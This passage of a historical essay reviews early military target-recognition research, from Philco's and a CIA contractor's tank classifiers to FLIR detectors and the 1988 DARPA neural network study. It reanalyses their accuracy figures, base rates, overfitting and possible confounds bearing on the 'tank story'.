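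Shadows are a more basic difficulty because no threshold removes them. If open ground measures 60 in sunlight and 20 in the shadow of a tree, a point on the sunny side of the shadow's edge with three neighbors in the shade has L = 480 − (5 × 60 + 3 × 20) = 120. The point just across the edge has L = −120. Under an overcast sky the same ground might measure 30 everywhere, so L would be zero at both points and the edge would disappear. SRI's engineers had also seen shadows produce edges, when their process drew half the outline of a building from its shadow.

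Branwen argues that the Philco group could not have made the mistake in the tank story, partly because the machine worked with black-and-white images. That alone would not prevent the mistake, since a plain brightness cutoff turns more points white in a brighter picture, and the Mark I also had black-or-white sensors. Preventing it requires an operation like the Laplacian before the cutoff. Branwen finds the 1964 description of that step "somewhat opaque," so the question of contrast remains open.

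Branwen also observes that the photographs seem to have been taken from too low an altitude for clouds to appear in them. That rules out a machine that looked for clouds, and a camera pointing down at the ground would not record the color of the sky, which some versions of the story mention. The light on the ground could still have differed. But most importantly, Branwen notes that the lighting appears similar across the pictures and may have been controlled. If so, the machine had no difference in weather to learn.

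Branwen states in the introduction that the researchers constructed their data correctly and so could not have run into the problem, but this evidence does not establish that. It better supports the detailed discussion, where Branwen only doubts that the network could have fitted itself to overall brightness. Neither Kanal's recollections nor the 1964 paper mentions a failure, but neither mentions a later test on new photographs that could have revealed one. Edward Fredkin later recalled raising an objection at a conference, but by his account he was suggesting a possible problem, not reporting a test.

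The design of Philco's machine is another reason to doubt that it could have relied on the weather for long. The network in the tank story gives one answer for a whole picture, whereas Philco's design moved a small window over the frame and gave an answer at every position. A machine that had learned "sunny means tank" would report tanks all over a sunny frame, and anyone who ran it over a single complete photograph would notice. If the engineers also took their non-tank samples from the same frames as their tanks, then both groups had the same weather and the same film. Harley, Kanal and Randall mention only that non-target samples were plentiful, as they would be if they came from the ground around the targets.

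### Secrecy and a rival technique

Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method had "worked well enough in practice" for the Army agency to classify the final reports of the previously unclassified project. "We were unable to publish the classified results!" he added. The Army then diverted the money it had promised for Philco's machine to a group working on coherent optical filtering.

Kanal, one of the designers, was recalling the project nearly thirty years later, and his account includes no error rates. The classification suggests that the sponsor thought the results worth protecting, but it does not show how good they were, and a fully satisfied agency might have kept funding the work. According to Kanal, the Army objected to the hardware. It had become "enamored" of the promise that optics could do the same job on a whole photograph at once.

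Optical filtering shines light through the photograph and through a reference pattern made from a picture of the target. The brightness at each point of the output shows how well the photograph matches the pattern there. The method was attractive because it made the comparison without scanning the frame point by point.

Harley, Kanal and Randall published their reply in 1968, with support from an Air Force medical research laboratory. An optical filter made from one example of a tank amounts to a single weighted sum based on a single sample, and they thought this decision rule was inadequate for the task. They also objected that the filter's output is a pattern of light, and something still has to compare every point of it with a threshold. They knew of no device that could do this for a whole frame at once with fine enough resolution while correcting for uneven lenses and variations in overall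 illumination, so in practice a scanner had to read the output point by point. The operator also had to repeat the process for each orientation and each type of target.

To compare the alternatives, Philco's researchers assumed 100 types of target and a frame covering 1,000 by 1,000 feet, or a million points at one foot each, typical of the film the Army supplied for such studies. A window rotated more than about three degrees from its target's orientation would miss the target, so each position needed 60 orientations.

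| System | Time per point | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computer, one step at a time | 1 microsecond | about 21 days |
| Optical filter, one pattern at a time | 1 microsecond | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Electronic, all target types at once, one orientation at a time | 0.1 microsecond | 6 seconds |
| Electronic, all target types and orientations at once | 0.1 microsecond | 0.1 second |

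The electronic system would scan the photograph line by line and feed the points into a long chain of storage elements, each new point pushing the earlier ones along. If a frame is 10 points wide, then points 3, 4, 5, 13, 14, 15, 23, 24 and 25 form a 3-by-3 square on the photograph. Fixed wires connect the storage elements holding these nine points to the classifier. When the next point enters the chain, the same wires carry points 4, 5, 6, 14, 15, 16, 24, 25 and 26, so the square moves one step to the right without extra scanning. As many classifiers as the budget allows can share the wires, one for each kind of vehicle.

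The figure of six seconds appears to be a mistake, because the authors proposed saving storage by using overlapping strips, in which the machine scans each point twice. Scanning two million points at 0.1 microsecond each, in 60 orientations, takes 12 seconds. In the comparison, they also assumed a scanner ten times as fast for the electronic system as for the optical one, because a moving spot of light can scan film faster than a camera tube can read an optical output. Part of the electronic system's advantage therefore came from the scanner, not the classifier.

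Speed mattered because a reconnaissance aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second would take a picture about every 0.6 seconds. At 6 seconds a frame, the machine would need 10 hours to process the pictures from one hour of flying, and at 12 seconds it would need 20.

Preston (1972), in *A Comparison of Analog and Digital Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, was more favorable to optics. He found that analog computers, including optical ones, offered much more performance for the money than digital ones for some tasks that needed fast but imprecise weighted sums, such as identifying fingerprints. He expected digital hardware to overcome that advantage within a few decades. His conclusion is compatible with the Philco group's, because the group wanted a more complicated computation than a single weighted sum. The group also had an obvious interest in the answer, because it had lost its funding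 to the competing approach.

### How many photographs a proper test would need

The same paper sets a much stricter standard for success than any used in the tests at Cornell. A million positions, 60 orientations and 100 target types give six billion chances for a false alarm on every frame. Harley, Kanal and Randall wanted no more than one false alarm in 100 frames, or about one error in 600 billion decisions. They counted false alarms per frame because they expected an interpreter who received a frame to search all of it, not just the spot the machine had marked.

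By this standard, most published results were discouraging. A classifier that is right about 99.9 percent of non-targets would raise six million false alarms per frame, because each frame requires six billion decisions. According to the paper, recognition rates of 90, 95 or even 99.9 percent "more often than not, demonstrate that a technique is not applicable" to the problem. The requirement was severe, since a machine that sent interpreters a tenth of the empty frames would still save them most of their work. But even relaxing it that far would allow only about one error in 60 billion decisions.

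The specification called for detecting 95 percent of targets that were in plain view and not camouflaged. It did not cover the tanks in the story, which were hidden among trees.

They then worked out how much testing it would take to confirm this performance. A machine that detects exactly 95 percent of targets has slightly less than a 5 percent chance of finding 59 in a row, so a run of 59 would be reasonable proof. With one miss, the test would need 93 targets. Confirming the false-alarm rate would take about 300 empty frames without an error, or 475 with one. If the test machine could recognize only one type of target, it would be allowed only a hundredth of the false alarms, and the number of error-free frames needed would rise from 300 to 30,000.

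No computer of the time could do this. At the speed in the table, searching one frame for one type of target would take five hours, and searching 30,000 frames would take 17 years. Philco's researchers thought simulations were useful for ruling out bad ideas on a few samples. To confirm a good idea, they wanted a prototype with the full classifying power of the final system and about a tenth of its speed, enough to process 300 frames in five hours.

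The calculation treats each frame as a separate draw from all the film the machine will ever have to examine, but 300 frames from one flight share the same sun, season and roll of film, which could confound the results. To guard against this, the testers would have to count flights and days as well as frames, and the paper sets no number for either.

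## A CIA-sponsored scanner tested on tanks and terrain, 1966

Philco's design checked 60 orientations at every position because a tank could point in any direction. NPIC, the CIA's photo interpretation center, instead paid for a scanner whose measurements would stay the same regardless of a target's position or orientation in the picture. The contractor's engineers tested it on photographs of tanks, terrain and other subjects, and described the results in the CIA's *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966). "Prenormalization" here means preprocessing that removes differences in position and rotation.

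NPIC's planners considered this step essential for any machine like the perceptron. In the CIA's *Research and Development Project Approval Request for an Automatic Target Recognition Study* (1965), they predicted an operational system about two years after a successful design study. Partway through the study, however, NPIC asked the contractor to stop designing that system and concentrate on tests.

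Reviewers removed the contractor's name from both documents but left its location, Falls Church, Virginia, in the request. Scope Incorporated, of Falls Church, had designed Conflex I, the computer the engineers planned to use. Scope was therefore almost certainly the contractor.

### Scanning with a slit

The scanner moved a long, narrow slit across the photograph and measured all the light that came through. Each reading was therefore the sum of the brightness along a line, whereas an ordinary scanner measures one point at a time.

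Suppose the picture contains a bright letter L, four squares high and three wide, on a black background. A vertical slit moving from left to right crosses four bright squares, then one, then one, so the readings are 4, 1, 1. Moving the L up or down doesn't change the readings, and moving it to the right only makes them come later.

Turning the L does change them, so the scanner needs slits at several angles that sweep the picture one after another. Four sweeps across the L, before and after a quarter turn clockwise, would give these readings:

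| Sweep | Upright L | Turned L |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 4, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Top to bottom | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Right to left | 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 3 |
| Bottom to top | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 4 |

The turned L produces the same four sets of readings, each one sweep later. If the rest of the machine does not use the timing of the readings, it gets the same information from the L in either orientation. Four sweeps at right angles can handle only quarter turns, but many slits at slightly different angles come close to handling any rotation.

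The method does not correct for size, since a larger L gives more readings and higher ones. It also adds together everything along the slit, so the readings for a tank include the trees and ground on the same line. In the 1963 CIA assessment of the perceptron and Conflex, NPIC's staff had noted that another group rejected a very similar system because several targets in one field caused trouble. The staff thought the slit scanner might overcome this but knew too little about it to be sure.

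### Ten filters and a substitute for Conflex I

The engineers had two processors for the scanner's signal. The time-domain processor gave the clearer tank results. It passed the signal through delay lines, which held a short stretch of it at once. Circuits continually compared that stretch with ten reference patterns, usually different sine waves, by calculating a correlation, a measure of how closely two patterns rise and fall together. Whenever the correlation with a pattern passed a threshold, a counter for that pattern went up by one. At the end of the scan, the whole photograph was represented by ten counts, which recorded how often each pattern had occurred but not when.

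The original plan was to feed the processed signal straight into Conflex I, which the government had supplied. Malcolm Uffelman of Scope had presented that machine in a paper at an Institute of Radio Engineers convention (IRE, 1962). Conflex I had the same number of light sensors as the Mark I Perceptron. A single circuit sampled up to 5,000 different groups of sensors in turn. For each group, it output +1 if the positive sensors received more light than the negative ones, −1 if they received less, and 0 if the two were equal.

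To learn a class, Conflex I added up these outputs over all the examples of the class and kept the totals on a magnetic disc. It then assigned a new image to the class whose totals best matched the image's outputs. Uffelman calculated that it could sort 5,760 patterns it had already stored into 48 classes with 99 percent accuracy. He wrote that its ability to classify new patterns depended only on how much they overlapped the stored ones on the sensor grid, which is why a shift in position reduced its accuracy so much.

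Then the disc memory failed. The engineers punched the scanner's measurements onto paper tape instead and wrote a substitute program for a small computer, the G-15, followed by a similar one for the faster SDS-925. In the first program, each of the ten counts controlled 100 inputs. A count at half its maximum set 50 inputs to +1 and 50 to −1, and a higher count set more of them to +1. The program multiplied each of the 1,000 inputs by a weight and added the results. As in a perceptron, the sign of the sum determined the class, and the program adjusted the weights until it had classified every training image correctly and by a sufficient margin. (The engineers called this a Conflex simulator, but Conflex I, as Uffelman described it in 1962, went through the examples only once and did not correct its errors.)

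A thousand weights is a lot for images of ten numbers. The coding makes different levels of a count linearly independent, like the eight letters in the Paper Perceptron. An error-free result on the training set was therefore no evidence that the machine had found anything tanks have in common.

### Tanks against background

In the main tank experiment, the engineers trained the machine on one set of images and tested it on others. The targets were tanks, and the background images showed natural terrain and other man-made objects. According to the CIA report, the machine classified 88.9 percent of the tanks and 61.4 percent of the backgrounds correctly, for an overall score of 84.3 percent.

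These three percentages are enough to work out how many of the test images contained tanks. If t is the fraction with tanks, then

88.9t + 61.4(1 − t) = 84.3

so t = 22.9/27.5, or about 0.83. That is five tank images for every background image. In a set of 600 images, 500 would have tanks. The machine would get about 445 of those right, along with 61 of the 100 backgrounds, for a total of 506. A device that answered "tank" every time, whatever the picture, would get 500 right, or 83.3 percent. The machine's overall score was only one point better.

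A fairer score gives the two classes equal weight. The average of 88.9 and 61.4 is about 75 percent, whereas always answering "tank" would score 50. The machine could therefore distinguish the two groups of images to some extent, but it was far from ready for screening. Suppose again that 10 frames in 1,000 contain a tank. At these rates, the machine would find about 9 of the 10 and also flag 382 of the 990 empty frames. The interpreter would have about 600 fewer frames to look at, but only one in 44 of the flagged frames would contain a tank. In the test, about 92 percent of the machine's "tank" answers were correct because most of the test images contained tanks.

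The engineers did not report how many images they used in this experiment. If they used about as many tank images as in their rotation test, which had 206, they had only about 40 backgrounds, and the 61.4 percent figure could be off by 15 points in either direction.

An earlier experiment also used unequal numbers of images from its three classes. The machine correctly classified 96.8 percent of aircraft, 67.9 percent of crossroads and 60 percent of bridges. The overall score of 81.3 percent implies that aircraft made up about half of the images.

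The engineers also examined how well each filter distinguished tanks from background. For each filter, they tallied how many images in each class gave a count from 0 to 9, from 10 to 19, and so on, then calculated the correlation between the two tallies. A filter that responded to tanks and backgrounds in the same way would score 1, so a lower score is better. The sine waves averaged 0.76 and another family of curves, the Laguerre functions, averaged 0.66. The engineers concluded that the Laguerre functions would classify tanks and backgrounds more accurately, and that a designer could pick the best filters for any given targets. Picking filters this way might well help, but the designer would need to test them on new photographs, because some filters will look good on a small collection by chance.

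The second processor worked in the frequency domain, measuring how much of the variation in an image was coarse and how much was fine. The engineers pooled its results for tanks with those for roads, buildings and other man-made objects. The processor found 362 of 471 targets (76.9 percent) and wrongly flagged 150 of 408 non-targets (36.8 percent). The two classes were closer in size here, so overall accuracy is more informative. It was 70.5 percent, compared with 53.6 percent for always answering "target."

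But these totals combine new images with training images that the engineers had shifted or rotated. The engineers wrote that most of their experiments used training images because a proper test on new ones was much more complex. The totals therefore do not measure the machine's accuracy on new photographs, which would probably be lower.

The engineers also had the machine separate pairs of classes, with very uneven results.

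| First class | Correct | Second class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 88.0% | Roads | 80.0% |
| Runways | 70.0% | Urban areas | 75.0% |
| Roads | 53.9% | Bridges and dams | 78.9% |
| Clearings | 63.2% | Woods | 58.0% |
| Runways | 16.7% | Orchards | 96.7% |

In the test on runways and orchards, the machine labeled nearly everything an orchard, so its 96.7 percent score is no more impressive than the perfect score on tanks that a device would get by always answering "tank."

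### Turning the tanks

The engineers stressed that they mainly wanted to show that recognition stayed the same when the image moved or turned, not to achieve a high recognition rate. To test rotation with the time-domain processor, they trained the machine on tanks and backgrounds, then scanned a second set of tank images at four angles.

| Rotation | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
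| Correct | 45 | 45 | 45 | 43 | 178 |
| Wrong | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 28 |

They used a chi-square test to find out whether the differences between angles were larger than chance would produce. If the true rate is the same at every angle, the best estimate of it is p = 178/206 = 0.864, and the error rate is q = 0.136. For n images at one angle, of which the machine gets f right, the test takes the gap between f and the expected number, np, and adds up the results for all the angles:

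χ² = sum of (f − np)² / npq

At 0°, the expected number is 43.2 out of 50 and the actual number is 45, which adds 0.55 to the total. The engineers reported a total of 1.29, though the table gives 1.16. Both are far below 7.8, the value needed to indicate a real difference at the usual 5 percent level. The engineers concluded that rotation did not affect recognition.

However, every image in this test was a tank, so a device that labeled everything a tank would have scored 206 out of 206 however the tanks were turned. The experiment shows that turning a tank rarely stopped the machine from labeling it a tank, but not that the machine could still distinguish a turned tank from turned woodland. This is a serious gap because the machine had labeled 39 percent of the backgrounds as tanks in the other experiment.

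The engineers warned that passing this kind of test shows only that there is no clear evidence against a constant rate. With about 50 images at each angle, the test could easily have missed a real drop of ten points at one angle.

The frequency-domain processor had a harder rotation test, with buildings at nine angles between 30° and 330°. The machine got 94 of 135 right, and the differences between angles were again within the range of chance. But the test did not include 0°, so it compared rotated images only with one another. If these buildings came from the training set, as the images in most of the experiments did, the machine had classified all of them correctly before the engineers rotated them. Rotation would then have cut accuracy from 100 to 70 percent, a large loss even if it was about the same at each angle. The scanner might have caused some of that loss, since repeated scans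 of one image did not always give identical readings.

### What else could have distinguished the images

The time-domain processor probably could not have sorted the photographs by overall brightness. An ordinary correlation subtracts the average from the signal and divides by the standard deviation. For example, four readings in a row might be 10, 20, 30, 20. If a brighter photograph adds 40 to each, they become 50, 60, 70, 60. If brightness and contrast both double, the original readings become 20, 40, 60, 40. All three sets have a correlation of exactly 1 with the pattern −1, 0, 1, 0. The correlation would therefore remove differences in both brightness and contrast, which Philco's Laplacian with a fixed threshold could not do.

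The engineers called their circuit a "tailored form" of the standard correlation and did not explain how they had tailored it. But 11 of its 31 amplifiers normalized the signal, and the circuit diagram includes a square root, which is needed to calculate a standard deviation.

This kind of normalization magnifies film grain over even stretches of ground, because it divides by a small standard deviation there. Grain also causes problems for a Laplacian with a threshold of zero. Two pictures of the same field on different film could therefore produce different counts, even if they were equally bright.

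The test on clearings and woods is the best evidence that the frequency-domain processor did not have access to overall brightness. Woods usually look darker than clearings from above, so a machine with that information should have separated them easily, but the processor averaged only about 61 percent.

Brightness was not the only possible confound. The photographs came from both the Army and the Air Force, and the engineers did not record which service had supplied which subjects. If most of the tanks came from one and most of the terrain from the other, the two groups could have differed in camera, altitude, sharpness or grain. Other details of the collection are also worrying:

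- A target took up only about a tenth of the frame, so most of the light that the slit measured came from the surroundings.
- The backgrounds included snow-covered and snow-patched terrain. The engineers did not mention whether any of the tanks stood in snow.
- Some of the target slides also showed opaque edges and what the engineers called "auxiliary information." An opaque edge makes an abrupt step in the scanner's signal, and subtracting the average does not remove it.

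The CIA request describes images of US Army tanks that varied in contrast, resolution and shadow, with some of the tanks partly hidden. This variation would have helped to prevent a confound if the backgrounds varied in the same ways, but the request doesn't describe the backgrounds. For the final experiments, the engineers chose targets with clear outlines, so they did not test the machine on tanks concealed in woods.

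The machine's many errors are evidence against a simple confound. If every tank slide had an opaque edge and no background slide did, a machine that could detect the edge should have done much better than 75 percent. But a cue present in only some of the slides could still explain part of the machine's modest success, and testing on images from the same collection could not have revealed it.

The engineers were more careful with drawn shapes, giving each the same area so that the machine could not identify it from the total amount of light. The machine then separated an octagon from a circle without error after only three passes through the training scans, although it needed more than twice as many for shapes that look less alike, such as a triangle and a semicircle. This impressed the engineers, but they had trained the machine on just three scans of each figure. If these came from a single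 slide, it could have recognized the octagon from a small flaw in the slide as well as from its corners.

### Over-training and the call for a common set of photographs

The engineers thought that "over-training," now called overfitting, might have caused some of the errors on the test. They had trained the machine until it made no errors on the training set, which forced the weights to fit even very poor examples of each class. The SDS-925 program could save its weights partway through training, so the engineers could have compared an earlier version with the finished one, but they reported no such comparison. The machine's score did fall sharply, from 100 percent on the training set to 88.9 percent on new tanks and 61.4 percent on new backgrounds.

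The engineers also acknowledged the weakness of their photographs. Most showed civilian rather than military subjects, and the engineers had judged the photographs' complexity by eye, without measuring image quality. They called for a standard collection with several hundred examples of each of several hundred types of target. Even 300 examples of 300 types would be 90,000 images, although elsewhere in the report they thought 10,000 or 20,000 would be enough for meaningful results.

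The engineers proposed a library of test photographs, mainly because nobody could compare one company's machine with another's. Companies seemed to choose test photographs that suited their own devices, since "good results promote any program," and one device might classify a photograph as an airfield while another classified it as a bridge. The library would consist of indexed film rolls showing each type of target at different scales and rotations, in different surroundings and seasons, and on film of different quality. The engineers also wanted the photographs processed to several levels of contrast and the machines compared directly with human interpreters.

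A library like this could also have guarded against confounds, but only if it included scenes without targets under the same range of conditions, and the proposal mentions only targets.

The engineers recommended building a prototype and wrote that it was time to do so. By then NPIC had already moved on to its January 1966 contract. O'Connor quotes the justification for that contract, which was that all the systems developed so far had "serious deficiencies" for operational use. The CIA's *Automatic Target Recognition Program*, a contract form that appears to describe the same project, called for a prime contractor to bring in other companies and consultants and evaluate several techniques before recommending a design.

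## Tank recognition without neural networks, 1970 to 1986

In 1966, the engineers who tested the CIA's slit scanner asked for a standard collection with hundreds of photographs of each type of target. An Army study of tank recognition in 1970 had 11 photographs, all of the same tank. By then the Navy and the CIA had stopped paying for perceptron research. Researchers working on tank recognition chose a few measurements by hand, such as the ratio of a bright patch's height to its width, and applied a statistical rule to them, such as Fisher's discriminant. From the mid-1970s, many of their images came from infrared sensors rather than cameras.

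### Eleven photographs of one tank

James Rapp of the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories worked on the study with Donald Roberts and Jerry Milton of the Rome Air Development Center. They presented it in April 1970, and it appears in the U.S. Army Research Office's *Proceedings of the 1970 Army Numerical Analysis Conference* (1971). The photographs showed a medium tank just in front of a thick grove. The tank turned 30 degrees in place between photographs.

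The researchers classified 134 small squares cut from photographs, rather than whole photographs. Each square covered about five feet of the scene. Seventy showed part of the tank, and 64 showed trees or foreground.

Rapp described each square by its geometric moments, which measure how the gray values in an image spread around their center. The calculation first turns the value P at each point into a share of the square's total:

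D(x, y) = P(x, y) / (sum of P over the square)

If x̄ and ȳ are the coordinates of the center, the moment of order i, j is

Mᵢⱼ = sum of (x − x̄)ⁱ (y − ȳ)ʲ D(x, y)

In a column of three points with values 10, 20 and 10, the points' shares are ¼, ½ and ¼, and the center is the middle point. The second-order vertical moment is ¼ × 1² + ½ × 0² + ¼ × 1² = 0.5. A fourth-order moment uses the fourth power of the distance, so it depends much more on the values near the top and bottom of the square.

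Nobody could say in advance which moments would help recognize a tank. Martin Levine of McGill University, who surveyed image features at the same conference, said that designers had no theory to guide them. Rapp tried 27 features, ten of them basic moments and the other 17 combinations of moments. He calculated them for the original squares and for two versions that emphasized detail, one using a Laplacian and the other a gradient based on squared differences between neighboring points.

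For each feature, Rapp found the cutoff that best separated tank from background, then averaged the fractions of the two groups that it classified correctly. Guessing would score about 0.5. The worst feature, a horizontal second-order moment, scored 0.58 on the original squares, and its vertical counterpart scored 0.74. The best, a vertical fourth-order moment, scored 0.84 on the gradient squares.

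Roberts and Milton then used all 27 features together. On the original squares, their classifier made one error in telling tank from background, a score of 99.2 percent. They had too few squares to set any aside for a test, so this score is for the training set, and Roberts called the results preliminary. With 27 features, a weighted sum and a cutoff can separate almost any 28 squares, whatever their labels. Roberts and Milton had only 16 squares of the tank's front and rear, and they split even those into two classes after looking at the data. Rapp's 0.84, though the best of 81 attempts, is a better guide to what moments could do, because a single cutoff has much less freedom to fit the samples.

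Rapp thought that dividing by the total removed the effects of scene brightness and exposure time. This works when every value is multiplied by the same amount, so doubling 10, 20 and 10 leaves the moment at 0.5. But the scanner recorded film density, which a longer exposure shifts by a roughly constant amount, and adding 40 to each value raises the moment to about 0.63. Differences in exposure could have affected the results, because all 64 background squares came from a single photograph and the tank squares came from several. They do not explain the 0.84, since a constant shift cancels out of the gradient.

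Weather is an unlikely explanation too, because the tank stood in all 11 photographs, against what Rapp described as identical backgrounds. The more serious limitation is that the classifier only had to distinguish one tank from one grove. (The conference program also has a talk on the following day by Marvin Minsky, who later told a version of the tank story. The proceedings do not include it, and nothing connects it with Rapp's study.)

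### Finding hot vehicles

A forward-looking infrared (FLIR) sensor forms its image from heat, which helps in finding vehicles because a running engine usually makes a tank or truck warmer than the ground around it. Honeywell was working on a target screener for such images by 1975, according to its report to the Air Force, *Augmented Target Screener/FLIR System* (1976). In June 1976 the Army's Night Vision Laboratory gave the University of Maryland a contract for similar work. Most of the money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), according to the university's *Understanding Objects, Features and Backgrounds* (1983).

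In *Object Detection in Infrared Images*, Milgram and Rosenfeld describe the first phase of the Maryland project, which ended in March 1978. They assumed that a vehicle appears as an evenly hot patch on cooler ground, but warned that this assumption sometimes fails. In cold weather, for instance, metal loses heat faster than the ground does. Sun, wind and smoke also affect infrared images.

If a vehicle is evenly hot, a brightness cutoff will turn it into a solid shape, but someone has to pick the cutoff. The Maryland program, Superslice, tried many cutoffs and compared the resulting shapes with the edges in the image:

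1. It smoothed the image by replacing each point with the median of its neighborhood, which removes specks without blurring edges.
2. It marked the lines along which brightness changed most sharply.
3. It applied one cutoff after another, and each time picked out every connected patch above the cutoff.
4. It measured how much of each patch's border lay on a marked edge, and discarded patches with a poor match, little contrast or an unsuitable size.
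5. When patches from different cutoffs lay one inside another, it kept the one with the best match.

In one frame showing a tank, 47 percent of the patch's border matched an edge at a cutoff of 14 on a 64-level scale. The match rose to 100 percent at 22 and fell to 43 percent at 29. The best cutoff also changed from frame to frame, dropping from 27 to 17 over ten frames, or two-thirds of a second, as the image faded. A detector with one fixed cutoff would not have worked for the whole sequence.

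A classifier then identified which patches were vehicles. It first rejected patches that were obviously not vehicles, such as those more than three times as tall as they were wide. It classified the rest by shape, using measurements such as height, width and asymmetry, and by contrast at the border. The match between border and edge was by far the most useful measurement for telling targets from everything else.

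The researchers ran the system on 174 small windows cut from FLIR frames: 75 with tanks, 34 with trucks, 55 with armored personnel carriers and 10 with no target. It found 158 of the 164 vehicles, or 96 percent, and raised eight false alarms, from which Milgram and Rosenfeld estimated a rate of about 1.3 per full frame. On four large frames, it found every target and raised 12 false alarms, five of them on reference marks in the image. Milgram and Rosenfeld thought the other seven agreed well with their estimate, but they had assumed larger frames. Correcting for area gives about 2.7 per frame, twice the estimate.

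Identifying the type of vehicle was much harder. In one experiment on 315 patches, the classifier correctly labeled 28 of 54 tank patches, 26 of 108 carrier patches, and 10 of 76 truck patches.

### Confounds the researchers caught

Milgram and Rosenfeld found two confounds in their own data. The vehicle types happened to appear at different sizes, and almost every measurement varied with size, so the earliest classifiers relied mainly on how large the vehicle looked. In response, they first separated small patches from large ones. Most of the carriers also appeared from a single angle, which made them look lopsided. The researchers wrote that a statistical classifier could use this to do well on the collection, but would then "unhesitatingly" label a carrier seen from another angle as a tank.

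They concluded from this that a classifier should include only measurements that reflect real differences between the classes more than accidental differences between the samples. They warned that with enough measurements, some accidental difference is virtually certain to separate the samples well, and the classifier will then do no better than chance on new ones. The tank story has the same lesson, though the accidental differences in this paper were in size and viewing angle rather than weather.

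The researchers found these problems by plotting each measurement for each class and asking whether the differences made sense. They had trained the classifier on half of the extracted targets, where it detected 73 of 74, and tested it on the other half, where it detected 73 of 76. This test could not have exposed the problems because both halves had the same mixture of sizes and angles. The halves may also have shared frames, since window labels such as 52T, 52R and 52A suggest that one frame often supplied a tank, a truck and a carrier.

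A second collection, called the Alabama data base, gave the system a harder test. The images came from a different type of sensor, with noise added to hide the sensor's classified characteristics. The system detected 60 of 65 targets, or 92 percent, with three false alarms in 48 windows. The researchers had to raise the minimum contrast first, so the system had been adjusted for the new data. Even so, most of what it had learned from the first collection carried over to the second, whereas the network in the tank story fails on new photographs.

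### How evaluators scored detections

Bruce Schachter's 1982 *A Survey and Evaluation of FLIR Target Detection/Segmentation Algorithms* reported a comparison that Westinghouse had carried out with Maryland. Schachter complained that researchers often tested an algorithm on a very small set of similar images, which let them tune it finely to that set. For example, if every vehicle in the set is at least 10 levels brighter than the ground, a cutoff of 10 will work perfectly on those images but miss cooler, dimmer vehicles in others.

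Westinghouse therefore assembled 50 varied images from the Army, Navy and Air Force, although Maryland's report gives the number as 52 in one place and 51 in another. Twenty of the images each contained four mirror-image copies of one small target picture. The copies tested whether orientation mattered, but they added less variety than four different targets would have.

People who knew the images marked the center and extent of every target by hand. A program's mark counted as a detection if its center fell within about half the target's radius of the true center, measured vertically and horizontally. Any mark outside that zone was a false alarm, and each extra mark inside it counted as a third of a false alarm. A program that marked three of an image's four targets, one of them twice, and also marked a bush would have a detection rate of 75 percent and 1⅓ false alarms, or 0.33 per target.

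Schachter also measured how well a program outlined the targets it found. The score was the overlap between the true and estimated boxes divided by the total area they covered. For example, two 10-by-10 boxes offset by five points share 50 points out of 150, for a score of 0.33. Most methods scored between 0.65 and 0.75.

Each organization ran its own algorithm, and nobody could change a setting during the final run. This prevented adjustments from one image to the next, but developers could still tune their software to the whole collection before that run.

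Superspike, the method with the highest detection rate in Schachter's comparison, repeatedly averaged each point with similar neighbors until the image separated into light and dark. It found 88 percent of the targets, but the University of Maryland reported 1.6 false regions for each true target, so only about one in three of the regions it marked was a vehicle. Schachter's own detector found 67 percent of the targets, with 0.69 false alarms per target. Maryland's researchers had dropped Superslice after preliminary studies, although it was the basis of their earlier 96 percent result.

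These figures are much worse than the eight false alarms for 164 vehicles in the earlier Maryland work, but the comparison is not quite fair. The Maryland system had a classifier to remove false targets, while Schachter was testing detectors alone. He pointed out that many false alarms are acceptable in a detector if a later stage will reject them.

### Bhanu's verdict in 1986

By the 1980s the military called this field automatic target recognition, or ATR. Bir Bhanu reviewed it in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a paper published in an engineering journal in July 1986. Bhanu did the work for it at Ford Aerospace, which built ATR systems. The paper described two approaches, statistical classification and expert systems that applied stored knowledge. Researchers tested neural networks on infrared images of tanks a few years later.

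Bhanu judged that researchers had reported good classification on very limited data, but that in practice the systems had been only partly successful and had produced many false alarms. He gave no rates, but he explained that the same target can look different to a sensor, other objects can have a target's shape, and something may partly hide the target. Developers had also worked with too few images and made little use of context, such as vehicles' tendency to travel on roads. He warned that changing weather could alter images substantially even within a small region. Engineers could read about these obstacles in a professional journal by 1986.

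Bhanu thought there was no adequate theory of what backgrounds look like, so developers could validate an algorithm only by testing it on a large collection of images. He said the collection should cover different terrain, climates and times of day, and include cold targets, partly hidden targets, decoys and burning objects. He suggested 10 to 200 samples for each combination of target type, viewing angle and scenario. For three types of vehicle, 12 angles and 10 scenarios, that comes to 3,600 to 72,000 samples.

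The field also lacked standard definitions for its scores. Bhanu counted false alarms per frame, whereas Schachter divided them by the number of targets. The program that marked a bush in the earlier example would have a false alarm rate of 1.33 by Bhanu's method and 0.33 by Schachter's.

Bhanu wrote that researchers usually divided their samples so that the training and test sets represented similar scenarios. This can give both sets the same confounds. But he added that the samples should represent the conditions in which the system would operate.

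## What the 1988 DARPA Neural Network Study said about target recognition

Bhanu's 1986 review dealt with statistical classifiers and expert systems, but by the summer of 1987 neural networks were popular again. About 2,000 people attended a conference on them in San Diego, and the armed services were starting neural network projects. Jasper Lupo, of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, asked for position papers on possible research and eventually received almost 300. Before the papers arrived, Alfred Gschwendtner of Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that MIT runs for the military, suggested a national study. DARPA put his laboratory in charge, and the full results are in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989).

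### Five panels and 250 briefings

The study began with a two-day symposium on October 8, 1987, and ended on February 26, 1988. Its director was Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who had worked on trainable networks since about 1960. Five panels examined the state of the technology, theory, simulation tools, applications and new hardware, and a sixth drew up a plan for DARPA. They heard about 250 presentations. At least six were about recognizing targets, including one by Lynn Garn of the Army's night vision center. (Marvin Minsky, who later told a version of the tank story, spoke on October 20 under the title "Progress in Neural Networks?" The list of presentations gives only the title.)

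The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job. The panels repeated these questions throughout the study. For target recognition, they had to rely on what developers told them or had written. The technology panel, which compared neural networks with other methods, said it had no time to produce its own comparison data. The study therefore did not itself measure any of the recognition rates it gives for military targets.

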